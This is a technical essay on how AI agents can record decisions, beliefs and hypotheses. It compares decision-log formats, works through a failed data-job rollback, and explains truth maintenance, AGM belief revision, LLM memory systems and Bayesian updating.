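Agno, a framework for building agents, comes with a ready-made decision store. Its *Decision Log* lists fields for the decision, its type, the reasoning, the situation, the alternatives, a confidence from 0 to 1 and the date. Two more fields, which the agent or a developer fills in later, record what happened and whether the result was good, bad or neutral. The harness puts recent decisions into the agent's instructions so that the agent can learn from them.

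The outcome field is useful but easy to misread. Suppose someone clears the disk at 02:45, just after the rollback. The job runs, and the store records a good result for a decision that was based on a false belief. In Agno's example, the agent gets back text containing the decision, the reasoning and sometimes the outcome, but not the confidence or the alternatives, so it may think an old choice was more settled than it was.

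A belief entry in the testimony record, Clifford's draft format, records a subject, a claim about it, whether the system affirms or denies the claim, and a state: believed true, believed false, contradicted or unknown. It also identifies who asserted the belief and lists the evidence. Nobody edits the entry afterwards. When two beliefs disagree, a conflict entry lists both. Its resolution may stay empty, but if someone resolves the conflict, the entry must record how, who did it, when, and which belief they kept. In the data job, "the disk is not full" and the later "the disk is full" would both remain, so a reader could see that the agent had changed its mind and why.

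Decision entries in the same format require much less detail. They must include the proposed action, its risk class, who proposed it, whether the system permitted it and whether it ran. A reason is required only for a refusal, the list of beliefs behind the decision is optional, and there is no field for alternatives. A record could therefore meet every requirement without explaining why the agent rolled back the release. Clifford also distinguishes between what a reader can check using the record alone, such as whether the cited evidence is present, and what the system only asserts. As of September 2026, he knew of no one else who had implemented the format.

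### The formats compared

The table covers only what each format explicitly provides for. An author can put anything into a free-text field, but a program can't rely on finding it there.

| Format | Alternatives | Evidence | Confidence | Condition for reopening | Link to superseded entry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, 2011 form | No | No; facts go under context | No | No | Yes | Expected consequences |
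| ADR, 2026 advice | Yes, with pros and cons | Links to supporting material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expected consequences |
| GitLab | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's plan file | No | In a separate section | No | No | No | Summary at milestones |
| *Lore* | Rejected ones, with reasons | What the author tested and did not test | Low, medium or high | No | General link to related commits | No |
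| Epistemic Agent | No | No | No | Only for hypothesis tests | No | Result of each command |
| Magentic-One | No | List of verified facts | Facts kept apart from guesses | Repeated lack of progress | No | Current progress |
| Agno | Yes | No | 0 to 1 | No | No | Yes, with a quality rating |
| Testimony record | No | Yes, for each belief | Four states, no number | No | Later entries replace earlier ones; no link field | Whether the action ran |

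No row has all six fields. The 2026 advice on ADRs comes closest, but it describes a document for people to read, and a program can't easily find the confidence or the reopening condition in prose. Sandulu and colleagues could not extract even the status, the simplest field, from 283 of their 1,060 ADRs.

### The rollback as a complete entry

The entry below combines these fields for the decision in the data job. It is in JSON, a common text format in which every value has a name.

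```json
{
  "id": "D-014",
  "written_at": "2026-10-06T02:40:05Z",
  "author": "data-job-agent",
  "goal": "Get the nightly data job running again",
  "target_host": "batch-03",
  "evidence": [
    {"id": "E-31", "observed": "disk 40% full",
     "host": "batch-08", "event": 5127},
    {"id": "E-32", "observed": "database login succeeded",
     "host": "batch-03", "event": 5133}
  ],
  "rests_on": [
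    {"claim": "H1 (disk full) is false", "support": ["E-31"]},
    {"claim": "H2 (password changed) is false", "support": ["E-32"]},
    {"claim": "H3 (file format changed) is true", "support": [],
     "inferred_from": ["H1 false", "H2 false"], "probability": 0.9}
  ],
  "not_checked": ["format of last night's input file"],
  "alternatives": [
    {"option": "free disk space", "rejected_because": "E-31"},
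    {"option": "wait for the engineer on call",
     "rejected_because": "the data is due at 06:00"}
  ],
  "reason": "H3 is the only cause left",
  "decision": "Roll back the release",
  "expected_result": "the job finishes by 03:30",
  "reopen_if": ["the job fails again", "E-31 or E-32 proves wrong"],
  "undo": "reinstall the new release",
  "status": "accepted",
  "supersedes": null
}
```

The mistake is now visible, because the job runs on batch-03 and the disk reading came from batch-08. A program could compare the two names and warn the agent before the rollback, but it probably shouldn't block the rollback, since evidence from another machine is often legitimate. This check works only if the harness fills in the host, the time and the event number from its own log. An agent that confused the two machines would probably write down the wrong name too.

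The 0.9 is the probability of H3, not a measure of confidence in the decision. Rolling back could be sensible at a probability of 0.5 if it is easy to undo, and reckless at 0.9 if it destroys data. Agno's single confidence value doesn't show whether it applies to the hypothesis or the decision. The entry includes the goal because a choice can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise has the harness store each decision with its goal, the constraints that applied and references to the evidence.

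Suh and colleagues recommend separating rejected options from deferred ones, and linking decisions to the files and results they produce. This entry could arguably list waiting for the engineer as deferred, since the agent can still do it if the rollback fails. The entry can't yet contain links to results, or an outcome, because nothing has happened. The harness adds those later in a new entry that names D-014. If the agent then reinstalls the release, the entry for that decision has D-014 in its "supersedes" field.

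### Which decisions deserve an entry?

Nygard reserved ADRs for decisions that affect a system's structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction or general qualities such as speed. The software company Polar uses a simpler test in *Record architecture decisions* (2026), asking for an entry when a decision sets a convention or is hard to reverse. OpenAI tells the agent in its plan file to record every decision, while Agno lets the agent judge which ones are significant.

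Small choices are too numerous for full entries. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) counted the unstated assumptions a model makes when it writes code from a short request. An assumption counts if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. Wu's benchmark lists 676 of these assumptions across 180 programming tasks, with two to five per task. For example, a request for a login system led to code that protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method, so the code could pass all its tests and still be insecure.

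Security choices appeared in only 3% of the tasks, so frequency is a poor guide to whether a kind of choice deserves an entry. The agent's own judgment may also be unreliable, because choices that later cause trouble often look minor at the time. The agent that wrongly capped a sample, described in one of Suh and colleagues' interviews, might not have thought the cap worth logging.

A reasonable compromise would be to require a one-line reason for every action that changes something, and a full entry when the action is hard to undo or affects anything outside the agent's workspace, or when the agent accepts a hypothesis that later steps will rely on. The harness should enforce this wherever it can recognise the action. Clifford applies the same principle to risk by barring the model that proposes an action from setting its risk class. The requirement is harder to enforce when the agent accepts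 a hypothesis, because doing so needn't involve any command.

### Why the entry has to come first

*Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (2024) was an early proposal to have a coding tool keep a file of what it had done, why and how. It requires a person to check the file, which is sensible because an account written afterwards can leave out dead ends and beliefs that turned out to be false. If the agent records its reason and expected result before it acts, the actual result can't influence the stated reason, and a reader can compare the two results.

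*Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) applies this order to single tool calls. It adds a "think" field to each tool, which the model fills in before the other values. If *x* is the user's request, *C* the context and *p* the values passed to the tool, then

P(*p*, think | *x*, *C*) = P(think | *x*, *C*) · P(*p* | *x*, *C*, think).

The first factor is the probability of the written reason, and the second is the probability of the values given that reason. The equation holds for any two quantities, but the design has the model write the reason first. Since a language model produces text from left to right, the reason can affect the values but not the reverse. The tool ignores the extra field.

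For the same reason, the JSON entry puts the evidence and alternatives before the decision. People usually prefer to read the decision first, and the 2026 advice on ADRs recommends that order, but the harness can rearrange the fields for display. Writing the reason first doesn't guarantee that the reason is faithful, because the model may have chosen the action before it began the entry.

### What entries cost

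The JSON entry above takes roughly 500 tokens. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning per decision, with the middle half between 642 and 2,605, for a small model that had to choose a direction at each step. A full entry would add about a third to the typical decision there. An entry in the Epistemic Agent's journal takes about 200 bytes, or some 50 tokens. In a run of 500 commands, short reasons of that length would take about 25,000 tokens, full entries about 250,000, and short reasons plus 20 full entries about 35,000.

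For people, the main burden used to be writing the entries. tianpan.co's *The ADR your agent never read* (2026) estimates that a motivated engineer needs thirty minutes per ADR, but gives no data. Agents remove most of that work, but someone still has to check what they write. Stetsenko concedes that people may approve poor entries without reading them properly. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of practitioners reported using AI to write ADRs but insisted that the rationale needed human judgment.

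Old entries also use up space in the agent's context. *Context Matters* (Gupta, Dhar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much decision history to give a model that writes architecture decision records (ADRs). Too little history leads to generic decisions, while too much may distract the model or exceed its context limit. Sandulu and colleagues report that a short window of earlier ADRs improved the results.

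Agno loads the most recent entries, which is simple but can miss the important one. If the agent learns about the wrong machine three hours after the rollback, D-014 may no longer be recent enough to be loaded. *Lore* retrieves the decisions attached to the file the agent is about to change. A harness could similarly retrieve entries by the evidence they cite, loading every entry that cites E-31 as soon as someone questions that reading.

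## How does a record let an agent withdraw a belief and what rested on it?

An agent can withdraw a belief and everything that rested on it if the record links each belief to the evidence and other beliefs that support it. A program can then follow the links from the withdrawn item to everything that depended on it. Searching the log for entries that cite the item would find only those that depend on it directly. In the data job, H3 (a changed file format) rests on the belief that H1 (a full disk) is false, and that belief cites a disk reading from the wrong machine. A search for the reading would find the belief about H1 but miss H3.

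Truth maintenance systems are programs that follow such links. Jon Doyle described the first general-purpose one in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), building on a program that Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman had written to analyse electrical circuits. The program keeps current beliefs consistent with the recorded reasons but never checks whether the beliefs are true. The name is therefore misleading, and Doyle later preferred "reason maintenance".

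### Doyle's network of reasons

In Doyle's design, a problem solver draws the conclusions and reports each inference to the truth maintenance system, which determines what to believe. In an agent, the language model would do the reasoning and the harness would maintain the network. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that the maintenance program treats every statement as a symbol with no internal structure. The program can't detect that a disk reading is implausible, but it can work out which other beliefs must be withdrawn if the agent withdraws the reading.

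Each belief is a node, labeled "in" if the agent has a valid reason to believe it and "out" if it has none. A node that is out may still be true. For example, "the disk is full" and "the disk is not full" are separate nodes, and both are out when the agent has no evidence either way.

The reasons are called justifications. The usual kind has two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out. A node may have several justifications, and it is in if at least one of them is valid.

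The out-list lets an agent record beliefs that hold unless there is evidence against them. For example, an agent normally assumes that its commands run on the intended machine. The harness could therefore justify "the job's disk is 40% full" by putting the command's output on the in-list and "the reading came from another machine" on the out-list. If the agent later learns that the reading did come from another machine, the justification stops being valid. A new fact has then removed an old conclusion, which can't happen in ordinary deductive logic, where extra premises never invalidate a proof. Doyle calls a node an assumption if its current supporting justification has anything on its out-list.

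When a node gains a justification or changes its label, the program finds every node that depends on it, directly or through other nodes. It clears their labels and works them out again from the nodes whose labels it hasn't cleared. It clears them all first because beliefs can support each other in a circle. Suppose the agent has noted that the rollback should work because H3 is true, and that H3 is likely because the rollback should work. If the program checked each belief against the other's old label, both would stay in after all the real evidence had gone. Doyle requires every node that is in to have a chain of support that doesn't lead back to the node itself.

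### Withdrawing the disk reading

The table shows the network for the data job when the agent decides on the rollback at 02:40 and after it learns where the disk reading came from.

| Node | In-list | Out-list | At 02:40 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: the reading came from another machine | Machine name in the event log, once the agent notices it | Empty | Out | In |
| The job's disk is 40% full | Output of the disk command | W | In | Out |
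| The password works | Output of the login test | Empty | In | In |
| X: something else caused the failure | No justification yet | No justification yet | Out | Out |
| One of the three causes holds | Empty | X | In | In |
| H1: the disk is full | No justification yet | No justification yet | Out | Out |
| Not H1 | The job's disk is 40% full | Empty | In | Out |
| Not H2 (the password is unchanged) | The password works | Empty | In | In |
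| H3: the file format changed | Not H1; not H2; one of the three causes holds | Empty | In | Out |
| Roll back the release | H3 | Empty | In | Out |

Once W is in, the claim about the disk loses its only justification and goes out. "Not H1" then goes out, followed by H3 and the reason for rolling back. The agent can keep the login test result because it doesn't depend on the disk. If the agent ran that test after the disk reading, restoring a state saved before the reading would have discarded the test result too.

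Withdrawing "not H1" doesn't make H1 "in", because nothing supports a full disk yet. H3 is "out" even though it may well be true. The labels "in" and "out" can't show that the agent held H3 at 0.9 and should now hold it at some lower value. Finding that value requires a calculation with probabilities.

The table also shows two gaps in the earlier decision entry D-014, which recorded the rollback. The entry derives H3 from "H1 false" and "H2 false" but omits the assumption that one of the three causes holds. If a fourth cause turned up, no link would lead from it to H3. The entry also cannot show whether H3 needs both beliefs or just one of them. If the agent had opened last night's input file and found a new format, H3 would have a second, independent justification and would still stand without the disk reading, but only if the record kept the two justifications separate. A single list of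 supporting items would make H3 appear to need all of them.

Relabelling changes what the agent has reason to do, but the old release is still installed. The harness therefore needs a separate node for the completed action, "the release was rolled back at 02:40", which rests on the event log and stays in. It can then search for completed actions whose reasons are now out and show each one to the agent with its undo instruction. The agent has to decide what to do in each case. Carrying out the instructions automatically would be risky, since the engineers may already have started working with the old version, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

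### From a failed repair back to the assumption

Now suppose nobody notices the machine name, and the job fails again on the old release. H3 and the completed rollback imply that the job should run. The harness connects this prediction and the observed failure to a node that represents a contradiction, and that node comes in.

Doyle's program then searches backwards from the contradiction through the justifications currently in use. It passes through H3 and "not H1" to the two assumptions underneath, that the job's disk is 40% full and that one of the three causes holds. The program records that these can't both be right in this situation, so that it won't adopt both again. It then picks one as the culprit and gives a node on the culprit's out-list a new justification, based on the conflict and the remaining assumption. If it picks the disk claim, W comes in, which means the program has inferred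 from a failed repair that the reading came from another machine. The last column of the table shows the resulting labels.

The program could equally have picked the other assumption and concluded that a fourth cause was at work, because nothing in the network shows which is more likely. It can also select only what the record marks as an assumption. If the harness had stored the disk claim as a plain fact with an empty out-list, the program would have had only the other assumption to withdraw, and the agent would have gone looking for a fourth cause. In an agent, the language model could choose which assumption to withdraw, since it can judge plausibility and the program can't. The search would still help by narrowing the agent's beliefs to two candidates.

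Researchers call this method dependency-directed backtracking, as opposed to going back to the most recent choice. De Kleer compares the number of calculations each approach needs on a toy problem with three variables. Each variable can be 0 or 1, each value requires a slow calculation, and two constraints rule out some combinations. Testing all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations, and returning to the latest choice after each failure takes 14. Dependency records make eight of those 14 unnecessary, leaving six, one for each value of each variable. The program skips choices that had nothing to do with the failure and never repeats a calculation. An agent would avoid unnecessary long test runs and searches in the same way.

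### Keeping rival explanations side by side

Doyle's network represents one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer found this inconvenient for diagnosis, which involves comparing explanations that can't all be true. If A and B contradict each other, Doyle's system labels one of them "out" (not currently believed), although it would still be useful to see what follows from each. Switching between them requires relabelling, and the same node can go in and out many times as the program resolves successive contradictions.

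His own system attaches to each belief the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let *J* be all the recorded justifications and *E* a set of assumptions. A belief *n* holds under *E* if *n* follows logically from *E* and *J* together. If a contradiction follows from *E* and *J*, then *E* is a "nogood", and the program never relies on it or on any larger set that contains it. The label of *n* is a list of sets that meets four conditions:

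- **Consistent:** no set in the label is a nogood.
- **Sound:** *n* follows from every set in the label.
- **Complete:** every consistent set from which *n* follows contains at least one of the sets in the label.
- **Minimal:** no set in the label contains another.

The data job involves three assumptions: A, the disk reading came from the job's machine; B, the login test used the job's password; and C, one of the three causes holds. "Not H1" is labeled {A}, "not H2" is labeled {B}, and H3 and the rollback are both labeled {A, B, C}. Before a risky action, an agent can use such a label as a list of what to check.

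To withdraw the disk reading (A), the agent checks which beliefs hold under {B, C}. The program tests whether any set in a belief's label is a subset of {B, C}. "Not H2" still holds because its label contains {B}, but H3 no longer holds because it depends on {A, B, C}. The labels don't change, and the agent can return to its earlier view by adding A back.

Suppose the agent now opens an input file and finds a new format. Let D be the assumption that this is last night's file. H3's label then has two sets, {A, B, C} and {D}, so H3 holds without A. H3 also follows from {A, D}, but the label doesn't include that set because {D} is enough.

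The agent then runs the disk command again and gets 97%. Let F be the assumption that this second reading came from the job's machine. If the agent took the two readings within minutes of each other, A and F can't both be right, and {A, F} becomes a nogood. The agent loses only the conclusions that need both, and can still compare what follows from A with what follows from F. De Kleer used this approach to find faults in electronic circuits, with a separate assumption for each component that the component worked as designed. A conflict between a predicted and a measured voltage narrowed the fault to a set of components, and the best next measurement was the one that revealed most about the untested assumptions.

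The drawback is that *n* assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ sets, or about a million for 20 assumptions, although the program stores only the minimal ones. De Kleer says that his system suits tasks that call for all the solutions, and that controlling a search for just one takes extra effort. An agent that follows a single plan probably needs only Doyle's network, while an agent diagnosing a fault would benefit from the sets.

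### The AGM theory of rational belief change

Doyle and de Kleer wrote programs, whereas Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson asked what conditions any rational change of belief should meet. Their paper *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985) set out what became the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials. The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set *K* that contains all its logical consequences. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the theory's three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it.

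If Cn(*S*) stands for everything that follows from *S*, expansion by *p* is

*K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}).

Contraction, written *K* ÷ *p*, has no such formula, because there is usually more than one way to stop implying *p*. The theory instead sets out postulates that every acceptable contraction must satisfy. It must add nothing new, leave *K* alone if *K* doesn't contain *p*, and succeed in removing *p* unless *p* is a logical truth. Revision then follows from the other two operations by the Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi:

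*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

When the agent finds that the right disk is full, it first gives up "not H1" and then adds H1. Adding H1 straight away would leave it with a contradiction, from which it could derive any statement in classical logic.

The AGM postulates don't determine which beliefs to give up. In an example that Almeida and Casals adapt, someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, and infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. On learning that it is in Brazil, the person has to drop at least one of the three original beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. AGM assumes that the agent ranks its beliefs by how unwilling it is to give them up, an order often called epistemic entrenchment. Almeida and Casals note that the theory offers little guidance on where this order should come from, and that exact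 revision is intractable in the worst case.

The most disputed postulate is recovery, which requires that removing *p* and then adding it back should restore everything:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*.

The recovery postulate is meant to ensure that a contraction loses as little as possible. But suppose the agent believes that the job's disk is 40% full (*d*) and therefore that it has free space (*f*). It learns that the reading came from another machine and gives up *f*, so it must give up *d* as well. An engineer then tells it that the disk does have free space. Under the recovery postulate, the agent must again believe that the disk is 40% full, although the only source for that number was the wrong machine. This happens because *d* implies "if *f*, then *d*", so *K* contains this conditional. Recovery requires the contraction to keep it, and adding *f* then brings back *d*.

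Sven Ove Hansson raised this kind of objection in 1991, with the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel. Makinson replied in 1997 that such cases rely on a person's reasons for a belief, which a bare set of beliefs doesn't contain, and that the recovery postulate is harmless for such a set. His reply defends the postulate as logic, but it also suggests that a bare set of beliefs is a poor model for an agent whose evidence can turn out to be wrong.

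### Should a reasoner keep its reasons?

In the data job, an AGM belief set *K* would contain H3 without marking it as a conclusion from other members. If the agent contracts *K* by "not H1", it may keep H3, because a full disk and a changed file format are compatible. Whether it does depends on the order of preference. Doyle's network removes H3 unless H3 has another justification. This follows what philosophers call the foundations theory, which says that a reasoner should hold a belief only as long as it has a reason for it. On the rival coherence theory, a reasoner may keep any belief that fits with the others and should change its beliefs as little as possible.

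In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued against keeping track of the reasons for everything one believes, because people have limited memories and the reasons would clutter them. Psychological experiments seemed to confirm that people don't keep track. In a study by Lee Ross and colleagues, students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received scores that the experimenters had made up. When the students learned that the scores were false, they went on judging their own ability as if the scores had been real. Harman thought this need not be irrational. In his view, people should give up a belief when they realise that its grounds were bad, but not merely because they have forgotten the grounds.

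In 1990, Gärdenfors used similar arguments for the coherence theory. He argued that storing and updating justifications takes a lot of resources, that people don't seem to do it, and that the order of preference can serve much of the same purpose. For example, if H3 depends on "not H1", the order can make H3 easier to give up than "not H1".

Doyle replied in 1992 that the two approaches differ less than their supporters thought, since a system that records reasons can also try to change as little as possible. He also disputed the claim that recorded reasons take more work to maintain. An order of preference that contains enough information to recover the reasons has to change whenever they do, so keeping it up to date takes at least as much work as maintaining the reasons.

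For AI agents, Doyle's side seems stronger. A harness can easily store millions of links, and the fact that people forget their reasons doesn't justify building agents that do. An agent that has lost its evidence for H3 in a compaction is like Harman's forgetful person and could reasonably keep H3. Harman's worry about clutter still applies to the context, where every link uses tokens, but the harness can keep the links elsewhere and load only those that a correction affects. The harder problem is getting the reasons into the record, which both sides of this dispute took for granted.

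### Who supplies the links in language-model systems?

In the systems of Doyle and de Kleer, the problem solver was a program that applied explicit rules, so it could report the exact premises of each inference. A language model's reasons are scattered through text, and some never appear there. Several research groups applied truth maintenance to language-model memory in 2026, and their systems differ most in how they get the links between beliefs and their premises.

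Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system whose links came with the test data. A language model compares new evidence with each stored memory and decides whether it replaces or contradicts that memory. An ordinary program then follows the links. A memory can be active, superseded, in need of verification, or of historical interest only, instead of just "in" or "out". If a hotel turns out to be fully booked, the record that it has rooms is superseded, the claim that it suits the trip needs verification, and the decision to book it becomes historical. These labels fit the data job better than Doyle's because they can mark H3 as needing verification and the rollback, which did take place, as historical.

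Each of the 100 test cases had three questions and six memories, three of them in a fixed chain. PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best rival method. Most of the benefit came from a separate component that warns the answering model when a question assumes an outdated fact. Without it, errors on such questions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. When Wang, Liu and colleagues switched off propagation along the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11 out of 300, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

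This is weak evidence against propagation. The answering model could see up to five entries at once and nearly always saw the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences by itself, which an agent with thousands of entries couldn't do. The study does provide clear evidence against overwriting old memories. A method that had a model rewrite them in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which keeps superseded entries, answered all of them correctly.

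In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each message in a conversation and translates it into operations such as "observe", "hypothesize", "undermine" and "revise". A program uses these operations to record what each claim rests on. Before the agent relies on a claim, the program checks that everything the claim rests on still holds. The links between claims came from the language model in some experiments and from the benchmark in others.

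Given correct links, the program found every step that depended on a withdrawn premise, and flagged no others, in all 64 scenarios. Checking only the steps linked directly to the premise gave the full answer in 13. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also got all 64 right when it could read the relevant chain of about 550 tokens, and 61 when it had to find the dependencies in a structured outline of 51,000 tokens. So a model can evidently propagate a retraction too, provided that someone has written the dependencies down. The program is faster, taking less than a microsecond even after 2,000 turns, and needs no model call.

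Extracting the operations from ordinary conversation was less reliable. He and colleagues wrote a 13-turn discussion in which engineers debug a failing system, much like the data job, and scored how well models recognised the operations. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious labels, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.91 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.59 with the same instructions. On the four turns where a claim's status or the set of possibilities changed, no model labelled more than half exactly right. Newer models would probably do better. The scores cover only the kind of operation, so they don't show directly how often the links were wrong. Extraction is much easier when each change is explicit in the text. On a benchmark of explicit edits to a set of premises, GPT-4o registered the removal of a relevant premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases.

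The effect on answers was similar. In long open-ended conversations, the system scored 0.249 on questions whose premises had later been revised, compared with 0.202 for ordinary passage retrieval. Where every premise still stood, the two were about equal, at 0.347 and 0.353. So the map helped with the questions it was meant for, but scores remained low because much else still went wrong.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for dependencies after the fact, when an agent returns to a team that changed its plans while the agent was away. The system searches the events the agent missed for any that might undermine what it remembers. It then checks each suspected pair of event and memory to decide whether the event invalidates the memory. For instance, a change of destination makes a train recommendation useless even if no message mentions the train.

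TRACE brought no consistent gain when updates stated openly what they replaced, since ordinary memory systems could handle them. When a change undermined a memory only by implication, TRACE was more accurate than the best of five other policies with each model tested: 52% against 30% with a Qwen model, 89% against 70% with Gemini 3 Flash, and 54% against 27% with a DeepSeek model. Removing the search for implied changes lowered the Qwen version's accuracy by 26 points, more than removing any other component that Xiong and colleagues tested.

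On a smaller set of the same tasks, though, the accuracy of reconstructing dependencies late fell from 73% to 43% as the absences grew longer. A rival system that updates its memory whenever new information arrives reached 81%, compared with 59% for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens. That system doesn't record justifications in Doyle's sense, so the comparison is only weak evidence that settling dependencies early is better.

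### What wrong links do

A missing link leaves a conclusion in place after its support has gone, while a spurious link causes a sound conclusion to be withdrawn. Both Xiong and colleagues and *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their own systems. No experiment described here measures how quickly the benefit disappears as links get worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues call such a test the decisive missing experiment for PACMI, and propose comparing perfect links with model-generated links and links corrupted at a known rate.

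A rough calculation suggests that missing links could often stop a retraction partway. In the data job, a retraction has to cross three links, from the disk claim to "not H1", from there to H3, and from H3 to the rollback. If an agent recorded 85% of its links, the share that the best model recovered for Sandulu and colleagues, and the gaps were independent, all three would be present only 61% of the time (0.85³). Wrong links like those the model suggested would also lead an agent to discard sound conclusions.

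A model that extracts links can also only connect beliefs it sees together. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes Tether, a system whose extracting model sees a limited part of the memory at a time. If the disk reading isn't in that part when the agent accepts H3, the model can't link the two. Asking the agent to name its grounds when it draws the conclusion avoids this problem. But the agent may leave out background assumptions, as it did in D-014, or cite a belief that played no part in its conclusion. The second risk is the concern behind PolyGraph, an audit of model-written justifications.

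Some designers reduce the risk by restricting what the network can contain. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) adapts Doyle's network to a company's shared knowledge. It keeps alternative justifications separate but drops the out-lists, so a claim can't rest on the absence of evidence. If a plan depends on there being no competing bid, some source must state that there is none. This rules out networks in which a belief undermines its own support, where Doyle's procedure can fail to settle on labels. It also means that "this reading came from the right machine" needs positive evidence, such as a machine name that the harness has checked. The paper's main experiments measure how well the system retrieves information, not whether its retractions are right.

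After an agent correctly withdraws a claim, it still has to answer the original question again. *MemShift* (2026) compares agent memory with build systems, the programs that recompile software when a source file changes. Build systems can safely discard an outdated result because recompiling is deterministic. A language model that reconsiders why the data job failed may give a different answer for reasons unrelated to the disk reading. In the design by Miracle and colleagues, the system answers the question again from current evidence if someone has used the withdrawn claim within the past thirty days. A different answer replaces the old claim, while the same answer on new evidence gives the old claim another justification. If the original evidence later returns, the system only proposes the old claim, and a person has to accept it.

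## How is a hypothesis followed from proposal to verdict?

An agent proposes a hypothesis with a starting probability, updates that probability as evidence arrives, and reaches a verdict when the probability crosses a threshold. The record has to keep each step because the agent may later find a mistake in any of them. For example, once the agent withdraws the disk reading that came from the wrong machine, it needs to use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of H3 (that the file format changed).

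### Bayes' rule on the failed data job

The rule starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a hypothesis *Hᵢ* and observations *e*₁ to *eₙ*,

P(*Hᵢ* | *e*₁, …, *eₙ*) ∝ P(*Hᵢ*) · P(*e*₁ | *Hᵢ*) · … · P(*eₙ* | *Hᵢ*),

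where ∝ stands for the rescaling. This form assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses is true, and that the observations are independent given the cause.

Suppose a full disk has caused about half of the job's past failures, so the agent starts with 0.5 for H1 (a full disk), 0.3 for H2 (a changed password) and 0.2 for H3. A reading of about 40% would be unlikely if the disk were full, because the reading would have to be wrong. The agent gives that reading a probability of 0.05 under H1 and 0.6 under each of the other two hypotheses.

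| | H1: disk full | H2: password changed | H3: file format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the disk reading | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability after the disk reading | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of the working password | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Probability after both | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Probability with the disk reading withdrawn | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

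For the disk reading, the products are 0.025, 0.18 and 0.12, and dividing each by their sum, 0.325, gives the third row. After both observations, H3 has a probability of 0.78, somewhat below the 0.9 that the agent wrote in its decision entry. Anyone who disagrees with the 0.78 can point to the prior or likelihood they would change, which isn't possible with the 0.9.

To withdraw the disk reading, a program multiplies the priors by the password likelihoods alone. The leading cause changes from H3 to H1. Doyle's network left H1 out, so it wouldn't have shown this change. If the agent now reads the correct disk as 97% full, and that reading is eight times as likely under H1 as under the other causes, H3 falls to about 0.05.

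The program couldn't make this correction from a record of only the latest probabilities (0.16, 0.06 and 0.78), because many combinations of priors and evidence lead to the same three numbers. It needs the priors and a separate set of likelihoods for each observation.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Two causes can occur together, as when a disk fills up on the night that a file format changes. The true cause can also be a fourth one, which has a probability of zero in this calculation, so no evidence could raise it. Reserving a few percent for "something else" would help, although the agent would then have to judge how likely each observation is under a cause it hasn't thought of.

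Failures of independence are harder to notice. If the agent repeats the disk command on the same wrong machine and counts the second reading as new evidence, H3 rises to 0.91 and H1 drops to 0.02, although the agent has learned nothing about the job's disk. A harness could catch this case by comparing machine names, but it would have more trouble when the shared errors come from the model itself. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a protocol in which one model judges every hypothesis against every piece of evidence in a single pass. It acknowledges that this correlates the model's errors and can violate the independence assumption outright.

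### Can a language model do the calculation?

Current models can apply Bayes' rule well if they are allowed to reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the priors and exact likelihoods for invented classes of protein and the results of up to six experiments, then compared the models' probabilities with the correct ones. Models that had to answer immediately were far off. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came very close, and their few errors were arithmetic mistakes.

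In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but sometimes made up results when it had no way to run one. With a Python tool, it wrote the simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

Filbry and colleagues also asked for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% and at least 90% with critics. When the questions were in separate conversations, the models' answers were inconsistent in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule of probability tested. Within one conversation, Gemini's rate of inconsistency fell to 10%, and a smaller model, Gemma 4, contradicted itself in only one of 30 cases. An agent that has just lost its context to compaction is probably much like a model in a new conversation. Filbry and colleagues therefore recommend letting the model make the updates while the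 harness keeps an explicit record of the model's beliefs.

The protein test supplied the likelihoods, but in the data job the agent has to estimate the 0.05 and the 0.6 itself. A second test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, used the models' own likelihoods. But it measured only whether a model's probabilities agreed with one another, so a model could pass with badly wrong likelihoods.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

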